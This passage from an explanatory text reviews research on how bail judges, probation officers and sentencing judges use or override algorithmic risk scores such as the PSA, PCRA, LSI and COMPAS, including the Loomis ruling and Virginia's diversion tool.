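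At least five of the 25 judges (20%) failed this test. They reacted too little to differences in risk, treating defendants with good and bad records too much alike. A statistical rule would have done at least as well as these judges under a range of views about how bad detention is compared with a missed hearing.

The remaining judges may have had good private information, or they may have made mistakes too small to detect with such loose limits. New York changed its bail law substantially in 2019, so none of these results describes its courts today.

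### Comparing 62 judges with the score at the same release rate

The New York judges had never seen the algorithm that researchers compared them with. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges saw a risk score and a recommendation, and they overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people the tool recommended for release and released 54% of those it recommended for detention.

A judge might override a recommendation because she thinks the tool has misjudged the defendant. Or she might agree about the risk but think that the court should release more people. Angelova and colleagues separated these reasons by comparing each judge with the score at the judge's own release rate:

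Δ = M(judge) − M(score)

M(judge) is the misconduct rate among the people the judge released, where misconduct means a missed hearing or a new arrest. M(score) is the rate there would have been if the court had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. A judge who releases 90% of defendants in order of their scores has a Δ of zero, even if the tool's designers would have released only 80%. A positive Δ means the judge ranked people less accurately than the score did.

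The court's records give M(judge) directly but not M(score), because the score would have released some people whom the judges detained. As in New York, the solution relies on cases from the same shift and period being assigned to judges almost at random. Angelova and colleagues took all defendants with scores at or below some cutoff. For each of the 62 judges, they plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants she released against the share of the group she released. They then fitted a straight line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. A judge who released everybody would have no selective labels, so the line's height at 100% estimates the misconduct rate for the whole group. They repeated this for a series of cutoffs that covered the judges' actual release rates, which ran from about 70% to over 95%.

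The line gave a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants, with a standard error of 1.0 percentage point, and 13.8% for the defendants whom the tool recommended for release, with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. Each true rate probably lies within two standard errors of its estimate.

| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judges with more misconduct than the score at the same release rate | 90% | 6.1 |
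| Judges with more misconduct than random release | 69% | 14.1 |
| Average increase in misconduct due to overrides, in percentage points | 2.4 | 0.5 |

Random release, which means choosing by lottery whom to release, gives a misconduct rate of 14.7% whatever share of people is released. The remaining 10% of judges did better than the score. In the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* (2025), Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90% and 10% figures in the abstract and describe most judges' overrides as no better than random. The 69% and 2.4-point figures and the standard errors come from the 2023 working paper.

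These shares are uncertain. Two standard errors either side of 69% run from about 41% to 97%, so it is not certain that most judges did worse than a lottery. The better 10% amounts to about six judges, and the margin of error on that figure includes zero. There is firmer evidence that judges differ in skill. For 54 judges with enough cases, Angelova and colleagues split the caseload in two and used the first half to predict the second, which would not have worked if the differences were luck. A judge whose predicted misconduct rate was one point worse relative to the score was 0.69 points worse on average in the second half, with a standard error of 0.27.

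The results also depend on extending the lines. Without any assumption about how detained defendants would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the score could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. But the researchers did not have to extend most of the lines far, because at the lower cutoffs at least one judge generally released everyone. When they extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the score.

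According to the study, the city could have lowered its misconduct rate by releasing everyone, since the rate was 15.9% among the people whom judges released and 14.7% among all defendants. The number of incidents would still have gone up, because more people would have been free. Judges released 83% of defendants, so each 1,000 defendants led to about 132 cases of misconduct. Releasing all 1,000 would have led to about 147. These figures imply that only about 9% of the people in detention would have missed court or been arrested, a lower rate than among those released. The margin of error is wide enough for the two groups to have been equally risky. Even so, there is no sign that judges as a whole were detaining the right people.

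### What the better judges did differently

To study the better judges, Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 into a high-skill and a low-skill group. They counted a judge as high-skill if the estimated probability that she did worse than the score was below 90%, so the group probably includes some judges who did worse. On average, the high-skill judges' decisions led to 1.5 percentage points less misconduct than the score at the same release rate (standard error 0.7), and the low-skill judges' decisions led to 3.5 points more (standard error 0.5).

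The two groups used the recorded facts in much the same way. They overrode the tool equally often and released similar shares of people at each level of the score. Both were about two percentage points more likely to release someone charged with a drug offence than the score alone would suggest, and 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole. In the predicted-judge test, the models of the two groups of judges' habits performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the score.

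High-skill judges did better than the model of their own habits, and low-skill judges did worse than theirs. This is partly because the researchers sorted judges by the misconduct of the people they released, so if the two models perform alike, the gap between the groups must come from whatever the models leave out, including luck. But the evidence that skill persists suggests that luck doesn't explain the whole gap. For the better judges, private information seems to have outweighed noise, which is the opposite of the New York result.

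Angelova and colleagues looked at how each group used information in the pretrial report that the score left out. Low-skill judges were less willing than the better judges to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult and people for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, even though both predicted it.

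High-skill and low-skill judges also set different conditions for defendants at the same level of risk. Low-skill judges were 9.9 percentage points more likely to require money bail (standard error 5.0). High-skill judges were 9.3 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions (3.2), 7.2 points more likely to forbid contact with people such as victims (2.5) and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision (5.8). To set a sensible bail amount, a judge needs to know what the defendant can afford, which the pretrial report didn't include.

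In a survey, 28 of the judges rated the importance of 19 factors in deciding whether to require money bail. High-skill judges were on average 16.4 percentage points more likely than the others (standard error 8.1) to give high ratings to facts such as mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. They were 19.0 points less likely (standard error 9.8) to give high ratings to demographic facts, chiefly race. Both differences are only about twice their standard errors, and they rest on self-reports from a small number of judges, but they fit the conditions that the two groups imposed.

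After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide, a rape or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, low-skill judges released fewer people. Their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.2) over the following four shifts, while those of high-skill judges rose by 0.2 (2.2). Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant, and a different judge had usually released the person arrested. The gap between the two groups of judges is a little less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance, but the effect across all judges is clearer. Release rates fell by 5.4 points (1.7), mostly because judges detained people whom the tool recommended for release, and returned to normal by the fourth shift. The fall was 10.0 points for non-white defendants (2.3) and 0.7 for white defendants (2.4).

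Judges' backgrounds do little to predict which of them will be more skilled. Experience, gender, race, politics, a law degree and a career as a prosecutor made no clear difference. Former police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group (standard error 11.8), but with eight characteristics tested, one result that strong could easily arise by chance.

### How much the extra fields explained

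Angelova and colleagues tried to encode any useful information the better judges had. They turned the remaining contents of the pretrial reports into data, including homelessness, violence in the detailed charge and the pretrial officer's notes, and added these fields to their models of the judges' habits.

This recovered almost none of the better judges' advantage. The table gives the difference between each misconduct rate and the rate under the score at the same release rate, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

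| | High-skill judges | Low-skill judges |
|---|---|---|
| Model of their habits, using the score's features | 0.2 higher (0.6) | 0.7 higher (0.6) |
| The same model with the coded fields added | 0.1 higher (0.6) | 1.0 higher (0.6) |
| The judges themselves | 1.5 lower (0.7) | 3.5 higher (0.5) |

The gap between the first model and the high-skill judges is 1.7 points, and the coded fields closed about 0.1 points of it. The standard errors are so large that the fields could have closed much more of the gap, or none of it.

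The result is puzzling because judges in this city usually decided from the report before the hearing. If the report was nearly all they had, its contents should explain their decisions. The coding may have been too crude. For example, a field for mental illness has the same value for a defendant who is stable on medication and one who threatened his neighbour last night. The better judges may also have paid attention to unusual combinations of facts, each too rare for a model to learn from.

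Some of their advantage may also have come from matching people with treatment and supervision, rather than from predicting misconduct. A judge who orders drug treatment may prevent an arrest, and the people she releases will then have a lower misconduct rate even if she is no better than the score at telling who is risky. The study can't separate these two skills because it attributes any reduction in misconduct to the choice of whom to release. If the advantage came from treatment and supervision, adding more fields to a risk score would not reproduce it.

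When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's simple points system with a model like the one used in New York, trained on the same features without the extra fields, misconduct fell by a further 0.4 percentage points on average. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95%.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran an experiment from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case at the first hearing after arrest, but showed it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the judge also always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Sometimes the defence lawyer explained how long the defendant had lived in the area and whether he had a job or family there,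 and sometimes the prosecutor added details about the arrest or the defendant's record. This is considerably more than judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually heard.

The judge could release a defendant on a signature bond, a signed promise to return, or require cash bail. A local formula turned the PSA's scores into a recommendation for one or the other. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge alone, the judge with the PSA, and the PSA's recommendation alone. It used interim data on 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial.

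An unnecessary bail order is one for a defendant who would have behaved well on a signature bond. The experiment makes it possible to compare the numbers of these orders with and without the score, even though nobody can count them directly. Suppose there are 100 cases in each group. Without the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 60 people who go on to behave well, and with it to 62. Because a digit in the case number decided who went into which group, both should contain about the same number of people, B, who would behave well on a signature bond. The judge then made B − 60 unnecessary bail orders without the score and B − 62 with it, which is two fewer whatever the value of B.

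The real differences were close to zero. The judge went against the PSA's recommendation in 30% of cases without seeing it and in 24% after seeing it, so seeing it had some influence. But it did not clearly reduce the number of unnecessary bail orders, or the number of people released on a signature bond who went on to miss court or be arrested. Nor did the judge get better at choosing when to override the recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that risk scores elsewhere also had at most modest effects on real pretrial and sentencing decisions. In Dane County, the same judge decided both sets of cases and may have applied what she learned from the score to cases where she didn't have it, which would make its effect look smaller.

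The PSA alone did worse than the judge in one respect, which is that it would have led to more unnecessary bail. The 943 cases in which the judge did not see the score show why:

| | PSA recommends signature bond | PSA recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gives signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge requires cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The judge gave a signature bond in 195 cases where the PSA recommended bail, and set bail in 89 where the PSA recommended a signature bond. Even if all 89 of those defendants would have behaved well without bail, following the PSA would have led to as little unnecessary bail as the judge's decisions only if at least 106 of the 195 (54%) had gone on to misbehave. Across the whole trial, no single type of misconduct involved more than about 30% of defendants.

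Whether this makes the judge better overall depends on how bad an unnecessary bail order is compared with a missed risk. For new violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude that the judge was better than the PSA alone if an unnecessary bail order counted at least 0.35 times as much as wrongly releasing someone. For missed hearings, it had to count at least 1.63 times as much. Below those values, the comparison was inconclusive. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any value between 0.01 and 100.

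This result need not contradict the mid-Atlantic study, because the two measure different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate equal so that a strict cutoff would not make a score look worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation as the county had set it up, and it called for cash bail in 36% of the cases in the table, compared with the judge's 25%. A stricter rule will produce more unnecessary bail even if it ranks defendants just as well. The county could have corrected that by moving the cutoff, without giving the PSA any more information. The trial therefore shows that following the recommendation would have been a mistake if unnecessary bail matters a good deal, but not that the judge was better than the score at ranking defendants by risk.

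*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that the original analysis of the Dane County data looked at only one judge. The mid-Atlantic judges differed so much from each other that a single judge in Wisconsin could have been as good as the best of them or as poor as the worst, which makes the result weak evidence about judges in general.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to decide each case. Like the PSA, it would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge did. Llama 3 had none of the judge's private information, such as the police officer's account, so the result doesn't show how well a language model could do with the whole file. Newer models are also far more capable.

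### Other goals, and arrest as an outcome

All three studies count it against a judge when someone she released misses court or is arrested, but she may have known the risk and had other reasons for letting the person go. At sentencing, judges may legally consider many such reasons, as a later section explains, but bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city were supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges there who released riskier people for other reasons therefore did worse than the score by the legal standard, even if they weren't bad at predicting misconduct.

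Some judges might care about violence and tolerate missed hearings, so Angelova and colleagues weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society. With those weights, 91% of judges did worse than the risk score, compared with 90% without them. Other judges might have given up some accuracy to treat racial groups more equally. About a third of judges did have smaller racial gaps than the score in release rates for people who posed the same risk. But the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so giving up accuracy for fairness can't explain the poor results of the rest.

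A judge might also be merciful to particular people, such as the young. She should still rank young defendants accurately among themselves, so her results should look better within that group. When the researchers separated defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges still did worse than the score in every group. Such mercy may therefore explain some of the original 90%, but not most of it.

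These checks work only for motives linked to recorded facts. Rambachan and Ludwig also allowed for judges who treat defendants differently by race, age or the seriousness of the charge, but they acknowledge that this leaves out other motives. For example, a defendant's family responsibilities may make him more likely to miss a hearing and also make detention more harmful. Releasing him may be reasonable, but if the data don't include those responsibilities, it looks like the judge misjudged his risk. None of the three studies can show how common such cases are.

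The other objection is that arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. Two people may do the same thing, and only the one who lives on a heavily policed street gets arrested. A score trained on arrests will learn to predict police activity as well as behaviour. A judge who was better at predicting behaviour could look worse than the score, because her correct judgements would appear as errors in the court's records.

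Missed hearings don't have this problem, because the court records them, and the main New York results concern missed hearings. In the mid-Atlantic city, most of the recorded misconduct was new arrests, so Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis with missed hearings alone. They found similar results, though from far fewer incidents. Missed hearings are an imperfect measure too. The court's file may look the same for a man who fled the state and a man who was in hospital for an operation that morning, and a judge who knew about the operation would have been right not to treat the second man as a flight risk.

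## Prison and probation staff who override recidivism scores

The bail studies infer what judges know from their decisions. Federal probation officers in the United States leave more direct evidence, because those who override a recidivism score at their own discretion must record their reasons. Selective labels are also a smaller problem in probation, because people on probation live in the community whatever risk level the officer assigns, so researchers can see whether the police arrest them again.

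### How the tools and their overrides work

Federal officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) for people on probation or on supervised release after prison. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) reports that officers score each person on 15 items covering criminal history, education and employment, substance abuse, social networks and attitudes to supervision. A total of 0 to 5 points means low risk, 6 to 9 low/moderate, 10 to 12 moderate, and 13 to 18 high. People at higher risk levels see their officers more often and are more likely to receive treatment.

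Canada and several other countries use the Level of Service tools, a family of similar assessments. Staff rate a person on risk factors such as criminal history, friends and attitudes, and the total score determines the person's risk category. The tools include versions for adults in Ontario (LSI-OR), adults more generally (LS/CMI) and people aged 12 to 18 (YLS/CMI).

Staff using any of these tools can move a person to a higher or lower level than the score indicates. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) gives an example of each. Staff might raise the level of someone whose offending seems to be driven by something the tool leaves out, or lower the level of someone who has a high score but is physically incapacitated.

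The federal rules allow an override when the officer thinks that the PCRA has under- or overestimated someone's risk. Four grounds count as "policy" overrides:

- a sex offence
- a pattern of persistent violence
- signs of severe mental illness
- youth combined with an extensive criminal history

An override for any other reason is "discretionary", and the officer must justify it fully in writing. A supervising officer must approve both kinds of override.

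Policy went further for people convicted of sex offences, as Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten explain in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (2016). It recommended that officers start them at the highest level and move them down if a thorough review showed they did not belong there. Under a later rule, officers wait for a background investigation before they assign a level.

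Under federal policy, overrides should be rare. Designers of risk tools have suggested overriding at most 10% of assessments, or even 2% to 3%.

### The area under the curve

Many override studies measure predictive validity by the area under the curve (AUC), as did the earlier figures for pretrial tools. The curve plots the share of reoffenders a tool would flag at each cutoff against the share of people who did not reoffend but would also be flagged. If every reoffender is paired with every person who did not reoffend, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the reoffender had the higher risk level, with ties counting as half.

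The table shows an invented group of four people, who make four such pairs.

| Person | New arrest? | Level from the score | After one override | With everyone at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| B | Yes | Low/moderate | Low/moderate | High |
| C | No | Low | High | High |
| D | No | Low/moderate | Low/moderate | High |
| **AUC** | | **0.88** | **0.38** | **0.50** |

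The score ranks A above C and D, ranks B above C, and ties B with D, for a total of 3.5 out of 4. When an officer moves C to high, the two pairs that include C are ranked incorrectly and the total falls to 1.5. If the officer moves everyone to high, all four pairs are tied.

Raising everyone by one risk level would leave AUC unchanged, provided that nobody was already at the top level, so general caution alone doesn't lower AUC. It falls when staff raise only some people and choose them badly.

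### What overrides did to the scores

The main studies cover adults and young people in Canada and the United States. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2023) covers young people in Québec. *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018) and *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) cover Canadian adults.

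| Sample | People | Share with an override | Direction | Effect on predictive validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario adults (Orton and colleagues) | 40,539 | 15.4% | 94.1% upward | Generally lower |
| Québec youth (Parent and colleagues) | 597 | 32.5% | About 93% upward | No improvement |
| Other young people on probation | 1,259 | 10.8% | Not reported | No better than chance among those with an override |
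| US federal supervision (Cohen and colleagues) | 259,571 | 10.6% | About 99% upward | AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 among those with an override |
| Canadian adults (Guay and Parent) | 3,646 | 6.5% | 93 upward, 144 downward | AUC fell among those with an override |
| Canadian adults convicted of sex offences (Wormith and colleagues) | 1,905 | 35.1% | Mostly upward | Lower, with the largest fall of the two groups |
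| Canadian adults convicted of other offences (Wormith and colleagues) | 24,245 | 15.1% | Mostly upward | Lower |

None of these studies found an overall improvement, and neither did McCafferty's 2015 study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, which Cohen and colleagues review. Staff there overrode 7% of scores, and predictive validity fell by an amount that could have been due to chance. Even MHS, which publishes the Level of Service tools, tells users in *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments* that clinical discretion reduces the overall validity of a risk assessment.

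One partial exception comes from *An Examination of the Professional Override in the Level of Service Inventory* (2014), a master's thesis on the same 40,539 people in Ontario, which separated types of reoffending. For people convicted of violent or sexual offences, overrides made the risk levels significantly worse at predicting reoffending in general but slightly better at predicting sexual reoffending, though that improvement was small enough to be due to chance. For people convicted of non-violent offences, overrides made no significant difference to any outcome.

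The federal results also depend on the type of override. Sex-offence policy overrides made up 45% of the total, and AUC for these cases fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Officers moved 93% of these people to the highest level, so nearly every pair became a tie, as in the last column of the invented example. Because the policy treated people with very different scores alike, the fall in AUC is weak evidence of what officers know about individuals.

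Discretionary overrides, which are a better test of case-specific knowledge, made up another 48%. AUC fell by much less for these, from 0.67 to 0.63. The remaining 7% were policy overrides for violence, mental illness or youth, and AUC for these fell from 0.63 to 0.60.

### The reasons officers gave

Cohen and colleagues sorted the written justifications for 11,502 discretionary overrides into categories. An officer could give several reasons for one override.

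| Reason | Share of discretionary overrides |
|---|---|
| Substance abuse | 25.1% |
| Mental health | 14.2% |
| Failure to comply with rules | 12.4% |
| Violent history or tendency | 12.4% |
| History of sex offending | 9.8% |
| Criminal history | 9.6% |
| New to supervision | 9.5% |
| Location monitoring | 8.9% |

More than half of the reasons for overrides concerned things that the PCRA already measures, such as substance abuse and criminal history. Cohen and colleagues call this double counting, because the same fact raises the score and then raises the risk level again through the override. Radiologists made a similar mistake when they treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own.

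An officer who writes "substance abuse" to justify overriding a Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) score may have information the tool lacks. The PCRA reduces a drug problem to a point or two, while the officer may have learned that the person relapsed last week and walked out of treatment. Many justifications described addictions at length, including failures to seek help. The categories used to sort the justifications don't show which of them contained new information and which restated the score.

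Some reasons had little to do with risk. Location monitoring and collecting fines take up a lot of an officer's time, and officers seem to have raised some people's levels to reflect the extra work. Frechette and Lussier (2023), in *Betting Against the Odds*, reached a related conclusion from the records of 15,744 adults in Québec. Overrides there were rare and concentrated in a few combinations of circumstances, which suggested that staff saw a mismatch between a person's predicted risk and how they needed to manage that person. A later arrest can't show whether such an override was right, because the override wasn't a prediction.

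Few of the reasons staff give for overriding scores resemble a "broken leg", meaning a decisive fact about the case that the algorithm lacks. In the smaller federal study, which covered 58,524 people, staff cited physical health and housing in less than 10% of discretionary overrides each.

### The people whose scores staff override

Overrides depend most on the offence. In the smaller federal study, staff overrode the scores of 77% of people convicted of sex offences, compared with 12% for firearms offences, 11% for violence and 5% for drugs. The rate was 10% for men and 6% for women.

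White people had a higher override rate than Black people (11.1% compared with 6.4%), but nearly all of that gap came from policy overrides. Discretionary override rates were 3.1% for white people and 2.8% for Black people. In the larger study, white people made up 35% of everyone assessed but 68% of those with sex-offence overrides.

Officers overrode 12.5% of low scores but only 0.2% of high ones, because most overrides raised the risk level and nobody can move up from the highest.

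In a sample of 1,259 young people in Québec, staff more often overrode scores upward for those with worse ratings on criminal history, friends, personality and attitudes, all of which already count towards the score. Staff were also more likely to override the scores of younger people, those with a sexual or violent offence, and those near the top of the moderate category. Overrides near the top of that category may be sensible, because the cutoff separates people with almost identical scores. Wormith and colleagues found that staff also adjusted levels based on characteristics unrelated to risk, which is less defensible.

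### Whether staff know anything useful

A fall in AUC among people with overrides doesn't prove that officers picked the wrong people. Suppose an officer moves ten people with low scores and ten with moderate scores to high, and all twenty are riskier than others with the same original score. AUC within the group still falls to 0.5, because everyone in it is now tied.

A better test compares people whose risk level staff overrode with people at the same original level who had no override. Cohen and colleagues did this in the smaller federal study. The table shows the share of people arrested within a year.

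| Level from the score | No override | Moved to low/moderate | Moved to moderate | Moved to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | – | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | – | – | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | – | – | – |

People whose risk level officers raised had about the same arrest rate as people with similar scores whose level was left unchanged. People whom officers moved from low to high had a 4.2% chance of arrest, compared with 32.0% for people who scored high. Arrests for violence followed the same pattern. Among people with moderate scores, 5.3% had such an arrest, whether or not an officer had moved them to high.

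In the larger study, Cohen and colleagues matched people on their PCRA ratings, age, sex, race and district, and found that the odds of a new arrest were about 60% lower for those with an override. But this analysis also held the final level constant, so it compared people whom officers had moved to high with people who had scored high. It confirms that upward overrides put people at levels that exaggerate their risk, but doesn't show that those people were less risky than others with the same score.

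#### Caution and policy

Even when officers used their own judgement, they did not clearly pick out riskier people. Among people with discretionary overrides only, the arrest rates were about 3% for low scores, 13% for low/moderate and 19% for moderate. The rates for people without overrides were 4%, 11% and 21%. This comparison weakens the defence that officers were following policy, but it does not test the defence that they were being careful.

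Caution can explain why nearly all overrides raise the supervision level. An officer might rather supervise ten people too closely than miss one who commits a serious crime. But caution doesn't explain why an officer raises the level for one person and not for another with the same score, unless the officer thinks the first is more dangerous.

But an officer may be worried about one particular crime. Only 3.7% of the people convicted of sex offences in Wormith and colleagues' sample committed another, while 44.1% reoffended in some way. Overrides that correctly anticipated a few sexual offences would look like mistakes in data dominated by other crimes. The Ontario thesis partly supports this argument, but its result could be due to chance, and the tool was already fairly good at predicting sexual reoffending, with an AUC of 0.74.

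#### The effect of supervision

An upward override brings closer supervision and more treatment, which may prevent the crime the officer feared. People who scored low risk but were moved to high had 3.1 contacts a month with their officer or others involved in the case, compared with 1.1 for those who stayed at low. Of all low-scoring people with an override, 55% received treatment paid for by the probation service, compared with 10% of those without one.

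Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate for people with overrides was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted risk levels. But both figures cover the same 27,480 people, grouped differently, so they would match whether or not supervision had prevented crime.

People who scored high are a more helpful comparison group. They had 3.3 contacts a month, about as many as the people whom officers had moved up from low to high, and 49% of them received treatment. Yet 32.0% of them were arrested again, compared with 4.2% of the people moved up. Similar supervision is unlikely to have worked so much better for one group, so most of the people whom officers moved up were probably not high-risk.

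The extra contact and treatment could still be hiding a smaller difference in risk. If they prevented a quarter of arrests, the 4.2% rate would have been 5.6% without them, and officers would have been right that these people were somewhat riskier than their scores suggested. The data can't show whether this happened, because supervision wasn't randomly assigned. Closer supervision might also lead to more arrests, if officers notice offences that would otherwise go undetected.

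Downward overrides avoid part of this problem, because people who move down receive less supervision. In the larger federal study, officers moved 175 people down to low risk, and 9.7% of them had a new arrest within two years. The rate was 18.7% among people with overrides who had scored low/moderate, the lowest level from which anyone could move down. At that rate, about 33 of the 175 would have been arrested instead of 17. Officers may have known something useful about these people, though some of the gap could arise if they mostly chose people who had scored 6 points rather than 9.

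In the smaller study, 62 people moved from low/moderate to low, and only four of them had a new arrest, too few to add much evidence. Guay and Parent also found that upward and downward overrides had different results, in a sample where most overrides lowered the risk level.

#### Rare facts lost in an average

A few overrides could be clearly right without noticeably changing an average over thousands. The smaller federal study includes 880 people with low scores and discretionary overrides. If officers had learned something about five of them that put their chance of arrest at 50%, the arrest rate for the whole group would rise by only about a quarter of a percentage point. That increase would be too small to detect in these figures, even though the information would matter a great deal in those five cases.

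In the same study, however, about 8% of the 285 people with low scores and policy overrides for violence, mental illness or youth had a new arrest within a year, twice the rate for low-scoring people without an override. The larger study's results were less encouraging. Over two years, the rate for people with low scores and this kind of override was 8.2%, not much higher than the 7.4% for those with discretionary overrides.

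Researchers could examine rare facts more directly by using the justifications officers have already written. They would group overrides by the fact the officer cited, such as a relapse or a serious illness, and compare each group's arrests with those of people who had the same score. Cohen and colleagues suggested such a study in 2016, but the larger study reports arrests only by broad type of override, not by reason.

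## Sentencing in Wisconsin and Virginia: facts that count for reasons other than risk

A probation officer who raises someone's risk level usually thinks the person is more dangerous than the score suggests. A sentencing judge may accept the score and still depart from it because the offender is 19, has a small child at home, or played a minor part in the crime. When a judge departs for reasons like these, later arrests can't show whether the decision was right.

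### Eric Loomis and his COMPAS scores

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences after a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, two of the less serious charges. The plea agreement allowed the judge to take the other charges into account at sentencing.

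The judge received a presentence report with a COMPAS assessment attached. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, but the prosecutor cited them as a factor in the sentence. When the judge ruled out probation, he mentioned the scores along with the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's criminal history and his record under supervision. He imposed six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

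Loomis argued on appeal that the scores violated his right to due process. He said that he couldn't check their accuracy because the formula was a trade secret, that they took his gender into account, and that they led the court to sentence him on group data instead of as an individual. His expert witness compared COMPAS to car insurance, where prices depend on how groups of drivers behave. For example, according to Wisconsin's corrections department, someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested early in life and has failed on supervision will get a medium or high score for violence, even if he has never committed a violent offence.

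Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) wrote the Wisconsin Supreme Court's opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which upheld the sentence and restricted how judges use the scores. She accepted that a sentence determined by a COMPAS score might not count as individualised, but thought that considering the score alongside other facts helps to individualise the sentence by giving the judge more complete information. The corrections department expects its staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the assessment doesn't cover, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion.

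Under the ruling, a judge may treat the score as one relevant factor in deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and what conditions to set. The judge may not use it to determine whether an offender is incarcerated or how severe the sentence is, and it can't be the deciding factor on community supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must now list these limits and warn the judge that:

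- the company that makes COMPAS keeps secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores
- the scores come from group data, so they identify groups of high-risk offenders and not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have asked whether COMPAS classifies too many minority offenders as high-risk
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it on a Wisconsin population, and such tools need constant checking as populations change
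- its designers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing

More openness and better data could deal with the warnings about secrecy, minority offenders and validation, and Bradley expected courts to update the list of warnings as research progressed. Even then, a forecast of reoffending would not serve all the aims of sentencing in Wisconsin, which are deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping dangerous people away from the public. The forecast has no bearing on how much punishment someone deserves for what he has already done, so the opinion calls it a "poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence.

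The limits are hard to apply. Probation is the main alternative to prison, so a judge who uses a score to help decide whether someone can safely stay in the community is also using it to help decide whether that person goes to prison. The court was satisfied in Loomis's case because the trial judge said afterwards that he would have given the same sentence without the score. Almost any judge could say that, and nobody could check whether it was true. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to make the rule more precise in a separate opinion, writing that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to explain the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She noted that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers.

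### What Virginia's judges did with a risk score

The Loomis ruling concerns how judges may use a risk score, while Virginia has evidence of their actual practice. In 1994 the state abolished parole, lengthened sentences for violent crime and, to free up prison beds, set a target of diverting 25% of non-violent offenders from jail or prison. Its sentencing commission built a risk tool to select these offenders and introduced it statewide in July 2002.

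The tool covered people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud who had no violent convictions and for whom the state's guidelines recommended jail or prison. It used facts such as age, gender, employment, marital status and criminal record to predict whether they would be convicted of another felony within three years. If the score fell below a cutoff, a ticked box on the sentencing form recommended an alternative punishment, but judges were free to ignore the recommendation.

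Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared the sentences of people just above and just below the tool's cutoff. These people are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their sentences must come from the recommendation. To find the tool's overall effect, they compared the change after July 2002 among eligible defendants with the change among ineligible ones. If reconvictions had fallen by two percentage points in both groups, for example, the estimated effect would be zero. They also checked whether the change differed for defendants under 23, and simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool.

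| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Just above the cutoff, compared with just below | 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, with sentences about 23% longer |
| Eligible defendants after the tool arrived, compared with ineligible ones | No clear change in incarceration, and reconvictions about 1 point higher |
| Defendants under 23, compared with older ones | Incarceration up by 4 points and sentences by about 12% |
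| The same age comparison if judges had always followed the tool | Incarceration up by 15 points and sentences by roughly half |

Judges therefore paid attention to the tool, but it didn't achieve its aims. Incarceration shifted from people with low scores to people with high scores but didn't fall overall, and there was no sign of the expected drop in crime. The small rise in reconvictions could be due to chance, according to a more cautious calculation in the researchers' *Online Appendix* (2023).

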